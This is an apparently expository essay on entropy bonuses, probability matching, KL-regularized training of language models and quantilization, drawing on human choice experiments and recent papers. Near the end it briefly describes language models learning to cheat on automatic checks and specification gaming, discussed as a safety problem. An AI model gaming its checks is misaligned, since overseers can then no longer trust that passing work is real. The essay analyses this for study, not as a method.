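If people's choices include an entropy bonus, they should prefer the less predictable of two gambles with the same expected utility. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction with snacks.

Twenty students in Salzburg went without food for at least three and a half hours, rated 18 snacks and then chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, from the six in the middle of that student's ranking. In half the trials, the experimenters kept the difference between the two lotteries' expected utilities within a fifth of the gap between the student's least and most preferred snacks. After three sessions of 100 choices, the computer picked one choice at random and ran the chosen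 lottery, and the student received the snack.

The researchers tried to predict the choices from the differences between the two lotteries in expected utility, variance and entropy. Expected utility and entropy both helped. Sixteen participants leaned towards the lottery with more entropy and four leaned away from it. The lean was statistically significant for 14 of the 16 and for three of the four.

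A model with all three factors beat one without entropy, with an exceedance probability of 0.99 overall and 0.92 on the trials with similar expected utilities. The exceedance probability is the probability that a model is the most common of those compared, estimated by a method that allows different people to follow different models. It can be close to 1 even when a sizable minority follows another model. If 16 of 20 people clearly fit one of two models better, that model's exceedance probability would be about 0.996, but the estimated share of people who follow it would be only 77 percent. The exceedance probability also depends on which models are compared, so a model left out of the comparison could still fit better.

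This first comparison shows that entropy affected most people's choices, but not that most people sought it. The model with entropy allowed the effect to go in either direction, so it also fit better than the model without entropy for the three people who significantly avoided entropy.

In a second analysis, the researchers fitted an active inference model, in which entropy always counts in an option's favour, and the same model without the entropy term. The version with entropy fit 15 of the 20 people better, though one person accounted for about two thirds of the difference in total scores. The total scores were almost equal when policy precision was the same for everyone instead of varying between people. Precision multiplies the entropy bonus, so letting precision vary lets the bonus vary too.

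The researchers then looked at trials in which the entropy model predicted an option at least 70 percent of the time and the utility model predicted it at most 55 percent of the time. Participants chose that option in 75 percent of these trials. This isn't an independent test, because the researchers had fitted both models to these same choices. Any other model that favours lotteries with more snacks could also have done as well.

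A second experiment replaced the snacks with colours. Nineteen people chose between sets of one to four colours, and after each choice they saw a square in one colour from the chosen set for four seconds. They too preferred the larger sets, although their only reward was seeing the square.

### Entropy or just more snacks?

All the snacks in a lottery were equally likely, so its entropy was the logarithm of the number of snacks. Someone who liked seeing more items on the screen would therefore have made much the same choices as someone who valued entropy. Lotteries with unequal probabilities could separate the two explanations. A lottery over four snacks with probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent has an entropy of only 0.17 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even lottery over two snacks. Someone who values entropy should prefer the lottery with two snacks, while someone who likes more items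 should prefer the one with four.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (Hartwig and Peters, 2021) describes it the same way and cites the experiment as evidence that surprise minimization explains human decisions better than utility maximization. But the participants had no options left after choosing a lottery, because the computer picked the snack. They may have treated the lottery like a menu, where a longer list is useful because people can choose from it later.

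A taste for variety could also explain the results, especially with the colours, where choosing a single colour meant looking at a predictable square for four seconds. Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) connect the entropy people experience to their choices when a task is dull, in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*. An ordinary utility function could include this taste by counting suspense or novelty as part of the outcome. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include entropy, but argue that active inference requires a preference for it, whereas a utility theorist has to add that preference as a separate assumption.

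Curved utility is a weaker explanation for the snack results, because an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between equally liked snacks and a lottery over them, whatever the shape of the utility function. The second analysis also estimated a separate value for each snack from the choices, which would account for any curve in how ratings translate into utility.

Noisy ratings are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors in measured utility can make another variable look important if the two are correlated, but the experimenters chose the trials to keep utility and entropy roughly uncorrelated. The values estimated from choices also correlated at 0.90 with the participants' ratings.

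Even if people value entropy, this wouldn't make them satisficers. A satisficer would accept either of two adequate lotteries, whereas most participants consistently ranked the larger one higher. The preference doesn't show homeostasis either, since nobody was correcting a deviation from a set point. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that maximizing entropy could help people who lack the time to work out expected utilities. That would be a form of bounded rationality, but they didn't vary the time available. The experiment also couldn't test for mild optimization, because it offered no extreme options. The researchers removed the snacks people strongly liked or disliked, which made the stakes low, and an entropy bonus should have the most influence when stakes are low.

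### Waiting for a better offer

An earlier brain-imaging study, *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014), compared the same two kinds of model with money at stake. It analysed 24 people playing a game like the one in *The anatomy of choice*, where waiting for a better offer risks losing the current one. The first offer was around 12 or 32 pence, and the better one was 80 pence.

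The model with entropy explained 81 percent of the variance in choices, compared with 78 percent for the model with expected utility alone. The difference was small, but the entropy model did better for 21 of the 24 people, and its exceedance probability was above 0.99.

In this game, an entropy bonus is largely a bonus for waiting, because accepting an offer makes the outcome certain. Other reasons to wait could therefore produce the same improvement. Both models also treated utility as rising in a straight line with money. A person who valued 80 pence more than two and a half times as much as 32 pence would wait longer than they predict, even without caring about entropy. Curved utility is therefore a more serious alternative explanation here than in the snack experiment. The researchers suggest that later models could include a penalty for waiting.

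### Later comparisons

In *Evidence for entropy maximisation in human free choice behaviour* (Rens, Lancia and colleagues, 2023), people walked through a virtual building, choosing first a room and then a door that led to a reward. One room let them choose between two doors and the other allowed only one. A model with both utility and entropy predicted their choices better than one with expected utility alone. In a second study, people preferred a room with four doors to one with three and felt freer in it.

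Unlike the snack lotteries, these rooms gave people real options, so the results are less relevant to the entropy of a plan's outcomes. An agent that scores complete plans gets no bonus for a door it has already decided not to open. It might still favour the room with more doors if it adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin by entering that room, or if it values variety in its own future choices.

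Other comparisons concern seeking information rather than entropy for its own sake. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, 25 people repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards, and active inference explained their choices better than reinforcement learning did. The task gave them reasons to explore, so a preference for informative choices could have helped them earn more. *Active inference and the two-step task*, which compares models on four public datasets, says it is unclear whether active inference captures human exploration better than existing models do across a variety of tasks.

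### Matching the frequency of events

Millidge and colleagues instead base their case on experiments on probability matching. In a typical experiment, a green light comes on 70 percent of the time and a red one 30 percent, in random order, and people earn money for predicting the colour. Always predicting green is right 70 percent of the time. Koehler and James (2014) explain in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* that many people predict green only about 70 percent of the time, which makes them right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

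Millidge and colleagues attribute matching to divergence minimization. They accept that matching earns less in simple tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration could make up for the loss when the environment changes. They call for experiments to find out which objective people follow.

Their explanation has a problem, because people in these experiments match how often events happen, whereas risk compares predicted outcomes with preferred ones. Suppose someone cares only about being right. Predicting green is right 70 percent of the time and predicting red is right 30 percent of the time, so the entropy of being right or wrong is 0.611 nats either way. Since the entropy bonus is the same for both predictions, a risk minimizer that prefers being right always predicts green.

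Letting the person commit to a lottery over predictions barely helps explain matching. Predicting green 70 percent of the time minimizes risk only if the preference distribution gives being right a probability of exactly 0.58. If that probability is 0.7 or higher, always predicting green is best. The information bonus doesn't explain matching either, because people learned which light came on whatever they predicted. A risk minimizer would have a reason to match if it wanted its predictions as a whole to have the same mix of colours as the lights, but that is a different goal from being right.

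Researchers also disagree about probability matching itself. *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy) describes matching as a common finding that conflicts with rational choice theory, under which people should eventually always choose the better option. *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (Vulkan, 2000) notes conflicting views about what the term means and whether the data are valid. Millidge and colleagues cite both papers.

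### Practice, payment and feedback

In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested how much matching depends on the task. People earned money for choosing the correct shape from two or three. One shape was correct 70 percent of the time, and the others shared the remaining 30 percent. The table classifies participants by their last 60 choices.

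| Task | Always or nearly always chose the best shape | Between matching and maximizing | Matched or chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 rounds | 5 of 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Three shapes, 240 rounds | 12 of 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Two shapes, 480 rounds | 13 of 39 | 8 | 18 |
| Three shapes, 480 rounds | 26 of 39 | 6 | 7 |

People chose the best shape more often as they gained experience, but most of those choosing between two shapes still didn't maximize when the number of rounds was doubled. A general drive to match doesn't easily explain the effect of adding a third shape, because a matcher would choose the best shape 70 percent of the time with either two shapes or three.

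Saldana and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that rewards and longer practice both tend to increase maximizing, but their own test of payment found no such effect. In one version, people who chose wrongly were shown which of the three shapes was correct, selected it and received the full reward, so mistakes only took up time. Their behavior was much the same as in the original version. Because they were shown the correct answer, a lack of feedback in the original version doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

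Baboons, by contrast, learned to choose the best shape almost every time if mistakes lost them food, whether there were two shapes or three. When they could correct their mistakes and still get the food, only 2 of 13 maximized, and most defaulted to choosing the same place on the screen.

Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match because they look for patterns in random sequences, and that they give up the search sooner when a third option makes it harder. They cite studies in which people maximized more after learning the sequence was random. But people also match when they see only summary totals, which leave no sequence to search.

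Another piece of evidence for pattern search has failed to replicate. An earlier experiment found that people maximized more when they had to do a memory task at the same time, as expected if the task interfered with their search for patterns. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with more than five times as many people and found no statistically significant effect (*Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*).

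### Settling for the first strategy that comes to mind

Koehler and James offer an explanation that comes closer to satisficing. They showed people ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red cup, and a dollar coin under one of them. A ten-sided die with seven green faces had determined where each coin went. People made all ten guesses before seeing any results, and the two most common strategies were to pick green every time or to pick it seven times.

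When the experimenters then described both strategies, more than 40 percent of those who had matched said that always picking green would earn more. In a second study, people who compared the strategies before playing were more likely to maximize.

Koehler and James suggest that people expect seven greens and three reds, so a matching set of guesses comes to mind first and seems good enough that they don't make the effort to think of another. That resembles Simon's search through options, except that people are searching for a strategy rather than an outcome. People choose better when someone points out the alternative, so matching is also consistent with a boundedly rational agent who wants as much money as possible. Both explanations account for matching without an entropy bonus.

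### Is matching an inherited habit?

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested an evolutionary explanation. Suppose a choice that suits the weather produces three offspring and the wrong one produces none. One choice is right in 70 percent of generations, but the weather is the same for everyone. A population that always makes this choice dies out in the first bad generation. If individuals instead make it with probability f, the population's long-run growth rate is

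ln 3 + 0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.7.

Maximizing this growth rate is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the weather's distribution and the choice probabilities, with the weather's distribution as the first argument. Neither distribution represents what an individual prefers, and this is not the KL divergence in active inference.

In the experiment, 82 people each guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear. One picture appeared 70 percent of the time. Some people earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, while others earned two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. Always guessing the more frequent picture maximizes earnings under both schemes, but the evolutionary model predicts matching only under the first. As predicted, people randomized more under the first scheme.

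Noise in the choice rule would produce the opposite result. The better guess earns 80 cents more on average under the first scheme and 40 cents more under the second, so a softmax chooser whose precision and preference sharpness are the same under both should randomize less under the first. Lo and colleagues also found that people randomized more if they had taken classes in probability and statistics or thought they had found a pattern, so the evolutionary model doesn't rule out pattern search as part of the explanation. Saldana and colleagues object that the evolutionary model doesn't explain why children and other primates maximize more than adults do, or why adults maximize more when they have a third option.

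## Is this the same as KL-regularized control?

KL-regularized control is an approach from engineering and machine learning in which an agent maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a base distribution, B. The base distribution represents default behaviour, such as an animal's habits or the way a language model wrote before its latest round of training. If π is the distribution over behaviours that the agent adopts, its objective is

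E_π[R] − (1/β) KL[π ‖ B].

The penalty's weight is 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty. Many papers use β for the weight itself, so their β is the inverse of preference sharpness.

To find the best π, multiply the objective by β and combine the logarithms:

βE_π[R] − KL[π ‖ B] = E_π[ ln( B exp(βR) / π ) ] = ln Z − KL[π ‖ π*],

where π*(x) = B(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z, and Z is the sum of B(x) exp(βR(x)) over all behaviours x. Z is the same whatever the agent does, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the agent does best by adopting π*. This is the default distribution with the probability of each behaviour multiplied by exp(βR) and then rescaled.

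Suppose the deer habitually feeds in the orchard on 20 percent of days, in the meadow on 50 percent and at the roadside on 30 percent. Its rewards are again ln 0.6, ln 0.3 and ln 0.1. The table gives the best percentage of days for each site.

| β | Orchard | Meadow | Roadside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 92.7 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
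| 10 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At β = 1, habit still makes the meadow the most common choice, although the orchard has a higher reward. At β = 10, habit hardly matters.

### Two descriptions of one objective

Now suppose an active inference agent has π* as its preference distribution. Setting C = π* and rearranging the derivation gives

risk = KL[Q ‖ C] = KL[Q ‖ B] − βE_Q[R] + ln Z.

The last term is a constant, so minimizing risk and maximizing the KL-regularized objective are the same problem. For a deer that always goes to the orchard, with β at 1, the three terms are 1.609, 0.511 and −1.204. They add up to 0.916, or −ln 0.4, which is the risk of the orchard under the new C. The identity also holds for behaviour over time if B, C and Q are distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) and R is the total reward.

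Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same equivalence and recommends viewing KL-regularized control mainly as matching a distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents a related view, in which B serves as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

The preference distribution C ∝ exp(βR) is the special case in which the base distribution is uniform. The divergence of Q from a uniform distribution over N outcomes is ln N − H[Q], so penalizing it is the same as rewarding entropy. Plain risk therefore has a default only in the formal sense that its base distribution makes every outcome equally likely.

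We cannot recover the default from C alone, because the same C can come from many combinations of habits and rewards. A deer that feeds at the three sites with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 might have the habits and rewards in the table. It might also have no habits and like the meadow best, or have no rewards and follow a habit that equals C.

We could tell these deer apart by changing β. If β doubled, the first would go to the orchard on 60 percent of days, the second would go to the meadow on about 60 percent, and the third would not change its behavior.

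### Defaults and wishes

In practice, plain risk usually measures how far a plan's outcomes diverge from the agent's preferences, while KL-regularized control usually penalizes divergence from default behaviour. A deer that follows its habits incurs no such penalty, however poor the food, but its plain risk would be 0.365 if its preferences were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

They also treat chance differently. A trajectory includes both the agent's actions and the world's responses. If B contains an accurate model of the world, the responses have the same probabilities under π and B, so those probabilities cancel out of the divergence. The penalty then depends only on how the agent chooses its actions, and a plan gets no bonus for having unpredictable outcomes.

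This changes the choice between the two heaters from the earlier example. An agent that minimized plain risk preferred the heater that works 90 percent of the time to the one that never fails. Suppose a KL-regularized agent uses each heater half the time by default and has rewards of ln 0.9 for a warm room and ln 0.1 for a cold one. Committing to either heater carries the same KL penalty, so the agent prefers the reliable one, which has the higher expected reward (−0.105, compared with −0.325). If the agent can randomize, it uses the reliable heater 55 percent of the time at β = 1, and more often as β grows.

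The identity still holds here, but the agent cannot bring its risk to zero. The matching C covers both the heater and the temperature, and under it the unreliable heater fails only 1.2 percent of the time. The agent can choose which heater to use, but it cannot make the unreliable one fail less often.

Dymetman traces KL-regularized control to work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) on "linearly solvable" control problems, in which the equation for the best strategy becomes linear and much easier to solve. Todorov's agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly, so it can match C exactly. Its default is how the system would move if left alone.

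A modeller can also give an active inference agent a default by multiplying each plan's softmax weight by the plan's probability under habit. This puts the default in the choice rule and leaves each plan's risk unchanged.

### The price of deliberation

The penalty can also represent the effort of thinking. In Ortega and Braun's (2013) version of bounded rationality, B describes what an agent would do without deliberating, and the KL divergence measures how much information the agent has to process to do something else. A larger β means thinking takes less effort relative to the reward.

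Gottwald and Braun derive the same formula from the principle of minimum relative entropy, which selects the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from B among all those with a given average. On this reading, π* reaches its expected reward with as little deliberation as possible.

A simple procedure shows how divergence relates to effort. Suppose the deer thinks of a feeding site at random, with probabilities given by its habits. With β at 1, it always accepts the orchard, accepts the meadow half the time and accepts the roadside one time in six. If it rejects a site, it repeats the process. It then feeds at the three sites on 40, 50 and 10 percent of days, as in the table, and needs two tries on average. At β = 2 it needs three tries, and at β = 10 almost five. In this procedure, the average number of tries is never less than e raised to the power of the KL divergence.

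Simon's stopping rule is a special case of KL-regularized control. Suppose the orchard and the meadow are acceptable and the roadside is not. A satisficing deer takes the first acceptable site that comes to mind, which is the orchard 29 percent of the time (0.2 / 0.7) and the meadow 71 percent. A KL-regularized deer with a reward of 1 for an acceptable site and 0 for the roadside approaches the same percentages as β grows. If only 10 percent of the options coming to mind were acceptable, either agent would need ten tries on average, and the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

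The satisficing here comes from the all-or-nothing reward. With graded rewards, the deer has no threshold. It sometimes accepts the roadside after rejecting the meadow, and with a large β it holds out for the orchard. The deer therefore chooses better when thinking takes less effort, as one would expect of a boundedly rational agent.

A standard active inference agent doesn't save this effort, because it predicts the outcomes of every plan and calculates every score before choosing. Calculating π* directly from the formula takes just as much work, because Z depends on the reward of every option. Gottwald and Braun distinguish models of how an agent reasons from models that only describe its behaviour as if it reasoned that way. The KL penalty may be only an as-if description.

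### The penalty in language-model training

Developers train language models with KL-regularized control, so these models are a large practical test of whether the penalty prevents maximizing. The base distribution is the model before this training, and a trajectory is a piece of text. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

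*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains why developers want a KL penalty. If one piece of text has the highest reward, a model that maximizes reward alone should produce only that text. In practice, such training makes models less fluent and less varied. The paper separates this problem from flawed rewards and too little exploration, since it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect search.

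One could try to include the penalty in the reward, by giving each text a reward of

R + (1/β)(ln B − ln π).

But *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that this reward depends on the model's own behaviour and changes as the model learns, so it isn't a standard reward. The reward for a text falls as the model writes it more often, much as the deer's reward for visiting the orchard fell with each visit when it was matching its preferences over a season.

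Whether this is enough to keep a model's answers varied depends on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers at the optimum:

ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( B(y₁) / B(y₂) ) + β( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ).

They describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which means a β of 1,000. If two answers are equally likely under B and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The optimum then has practically a single peak, so a model that has lost its variety may simply have optimized the objective its developers set.

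Giving correct answers equal rewards doesn't restore the variety. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under B, it remains 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty only makes wrong answers rarer.

When rewards and base probabilities both differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of their examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under B as an answer with a reward of 1. At the optimum, the answer with a reward of 1 is more likely only when β is above about 7.6.

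GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that uses a threshold. They pick the answer above the threshold that is most likely under B, then adjust the rewards of the other answers above the threshold until all are equally likely at the optimum. This resembles the plateau of acceptable states because an answer that barely meets the threshold is as good as the best one. Unlike a satisficer, the model is also trained to use all the acceptable answers equally often. They report that the change improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

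### When answers are only right or wrong

Dymetman studies the case in which correct answers have a reward of 1 and all others have 0. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a variety of correct answers. The penalty breaks this tie. As β grows, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is B with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option produces the same distribution.

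If a fraction A of the base model's answers are correct, the optimum is correct with probability

A exp(β) / (1 − A + A exp(β)).

Raising a base model's accuracy from 10 percent to 90 percent takes a β of only about 4.4, and raising it from 50 percent to 90 percent takes about 2.2. With a β of 1,000, practically no answers are wrong in either case.

However, a trained model may not be able to reach this optimum. Dymetman demonstrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The trained model generates each symbol based only on the one before it. The last symbol therefore can't depend directly on the first, so the trained model cannot reproduce the filtered model.

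| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 5, the trained model has learned a rule it can follow, which is to keep repeating the same symbol. At β = 10, it almost never produces two of the three sequences that fit this rule. A model with the same limitation could have stayed much closer to the filtered distribution, but would have produced more invalid sequences. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. It still collapsed at large β, because the strong pressure towards validity early in training moved it in the wrong direction.

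The arithmetic is similar for longer texts. The divergence for always giving one fixed answer is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability under B. For a long answer with a base probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, that is 200 nats, but at β = 1,000 the penalty is only 0.2 units of reward. A model that is right 75 percent of the time with varied answers would gain by memorizing a single answer that is always right.

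A model that collapses onto one correct answer isn't necessarily maximizing, since a maximizer would be indifferent among answers with the same reward. In Dymetman's example, the model narrows its range because it can produce valid sequences more reliably that way, and the KL penalty is too weak to outweigh even a small gain in reliability.

### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the main cause is the reward objective itself. They analyse an idealized learner that follows the gradient of expected reward. The probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, then change according to

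d/dt ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger boost. This makes it more common still, so a small initial difference can grow into a large one.

The equation covers expected reward without a KL penalty, which would pull the ratio back towards its value under B. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the collapse, but they object that it leaves the cause in place and needs careful tuning. The boost also weakens as the model improves, because a correct answer earns barely more than the average reward once most answers are correct. Sinha and colleagues thus explain how a model can drift away from the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, in which equally good answers keep their original ratio.

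Their alternative divides the reward for each outcome by how often the outcome occurs. At the resulting equilibrium, an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which is a form of probability matching. They compared this method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. They tested both on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers. Both methods included a KL penalty towards the original language model. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that the trained models found.

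| Task | GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5 | 60.7 |

In a separate grid task, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals had the same reward. GRPO with an entropy bonus went to the first goal almost every time. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would have gone there 83 percent of the time, so the number of paths explains some of the imbalance, as it did for the deer with three paths to the roadside, but not all of it.

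The loss of variety can also make a model worse at its task. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, until its score on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, was about to fall. They then continued training with penalties of different weights for departing from this best version. With weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 (β from 1,000 down to 10), the penalty only delayed the decline. With a weight of 1, the score neither fell nor improved. They note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used a weight of 0.001.

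Without a penalty, the model's reward on its training problems had kept rising while its competition score fell. It was still maximizing reward, but with methods that didn't work on new problems. The usual penalty allows this because it penalizes a model for writing things that B makes unlikely, but only slightly for no longer writing things that B makes likely. If a model keeps only 1 percent of what it used to write, measured by probability and in the original proportions, its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty reduces its reward by less than 0.005.

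The same researchers got better results by adding a correct answer from the earlier model to each group of training examples and changing the objective to account for the mixture. The competition score rose from 37.1 to 43.0 percent after 200 more training steps. Other researchers have removed the KL penalty, swapped the order of its arguments or varied its weight during training. *SAGE* (2026) reviews these attempts and argues that relaxing the penalty doesn't resolve the conflict between exploring new answers and exploiting known ones.

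In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend the analysis from answers to strategies, which they define as groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty weight, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. Suppose a strategy has a base probability of 1 percent and an average reward 0.05 higher than that of every alternative. At β = 10 its probability rises to only 1.6 percent, but at β = 1,000 it is practically 100 percent.

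In their experiments, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2026 AIME from 13.3 to 43.3 percent, with or without a KL penalty, but accuracy later fell abruptly in both cases. Their method prompted the model with four strategies for each problem and added a term that kept any one strategy from growing much faster than the others. It reached 56.7 percent. The prompts alone gave no improvement over GRPO, so the gain seems to depend on keeping the strategies balanced. The models in this experiment and the *ARMOR* experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the penalty weights that work may differ in larger systems.

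### Possible but never seen

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They train one language model to write subtly wrong steps in a mathematical argument and another to detect them. Both models' training objectives include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They prove that if B gives every option a positive probability, the optimum does too, because exp(βR) is never zero. They conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

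The proof is correct and compatible with everything GX-Chen and colleagues found. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 1,000, the worse answer keeps a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is above zero but too small for anyone ever to see the model produce it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best options as the penalty weight approaches zero.

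Positive probabilities are also weak evidence that a penalty is working. Language models normally choose each word with a softmax, which never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so even a model trained on reward alone gives every text a positive probability. A better test is to count how many different answers appear in a realistic number of samples, as in the HypoSpace experiment.

A penalty limits maximizing only if it is large compared with the differences in reward. At the optimum, an agent gives up at most −ln B(x) / β in expected reward, where x is the best option and B(x) is its probability under the default. This corresponds to the ln N / β bound for plain risk, with 1/B(x) in place of the number of outcomes N. The agent gives up little if the best option is already fairly common under B, but if that option is extremely rare, the penalty can limit maximizing even at a large β.

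Minimizing a divergence can also preserve variety reliably if the target is varied. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents a model's old and new skills as two bell curves. If the target assigns a fixed share of probability to the old skill, training that minimizes KL[Q ‖ C] preserves that share. In one of the reward-based methods the paper analyses, the target depends on the rewards and a KL penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the model moves all its probability to the skill with the higher reward.

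## Is a preference distribution a form of quantilization?

A quantilizer limits how far an agent departs from a base distribution by limiting each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. It addresses utility functions that leave out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

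A quantilizer with fraction q chooses an action in three steps:

1. It ranks the available actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, it collects actions until their probabilities under the base distribution B add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
3. It picks an action from the collection at random, in proportion to the probability each one contributed.

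Suppose the deer's habits are again 20 percent orchard, 50 percent meadow and 30 percent roadside, and it ranks the sites in that order. The table gives the percentage of days it would spend at each.

| q | Orchard | Meadow | Roadside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 28.6 | 71.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |

When q is 1, the deer follows its habits, and when q is small enough, it maximizes. When q is 0.7, it behaves exactly like the satisficing deer that takes the first acceptable site that comes to mind. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, although its threshold depends on what is common under B rather than on a fixed standard for what is good enough.

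### The guarantee

An action contributes at most B(a) to the collection, and the last step divides each contribution by q. If π(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

π(a) ≤ B(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designer has never thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

E_π[c] ≤ E_B[c] / q.

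If human traders cause an average of $1 of hidden damage per trade, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses their trades as its base distribution causes at most $10 per trade on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the damage is.

No strategy with the same guarantee on costs gets more utility than a quantilizer. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does, its costs could be t times as high, because all the cost might lie in that action. To guarantee costs of at most 1/q times those of the base distribution, an agent therefore can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, it gets the most utility by raising the probability of the highest-utility actions as far as allowed and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

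### A quantilizer as a distribution matcher

Any quantilizer is also an agent that matches a preference distribution. Let C(a) be B(a)/q for the actions in the top fraction q and zero for the others, with the last action again counted only in part. An agent that can adopt any distribution over actions and minimizes its KL divergence from C will adopt C, so it quantilizes.

Dymetman's filtered model is a quantilizer whose q is the share of right answers under B. KL-regularized control approaches this model when answers are only right or wrong and the penalty is weak. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to language models that learn to cheat on automatic checks. At the optimum, cheats make up the same share of accepted answers as they did under B, whatever the weight of the penalty. Suppose the check accepts 10 percent of the base model's answers, and 2 percent of the accepted answers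 are cheats. When every answer passes, cheats rise from 0.2 percent of all answers to 2 percent, the full factor of 1/q.

Active inference agents usually lack both things the guarantee depends on. The first is a trusted base distribution, since their preference distribution normally describes wishes rather than anyone's behaviour. If C is proportional to exp(βR) and R mistakenly gives a disastrous outcome a very high reward, C assigns that outcome a high probability, even if no person would ever bring it about.

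The second is sampling. Suppose we give the deer the quantilizer's preferences for q = 0.7, which are 0.286 for the orchard and 0.714 for the meadow. If the deer scores only plans with certain outcomes and picks the best, it feeds in the meadow every day. That is twice as often as it does by habit, whereas the quantilizer can choose the meadow at most 1.43 times as often.

The gap can be much larger with more actions. Suppose the top 1 percent of B consists of 1,000 actions, each with a base probability of one in 100,000. A quantilizer takes each of them one time in 1,000, which is 100 times as often as under B. An agent that always takes the same one takes it 100,000 times as often as under B. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that with a continuum of actions, the possible loss from settling on one has no limit, including for agents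 that pick the action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour.

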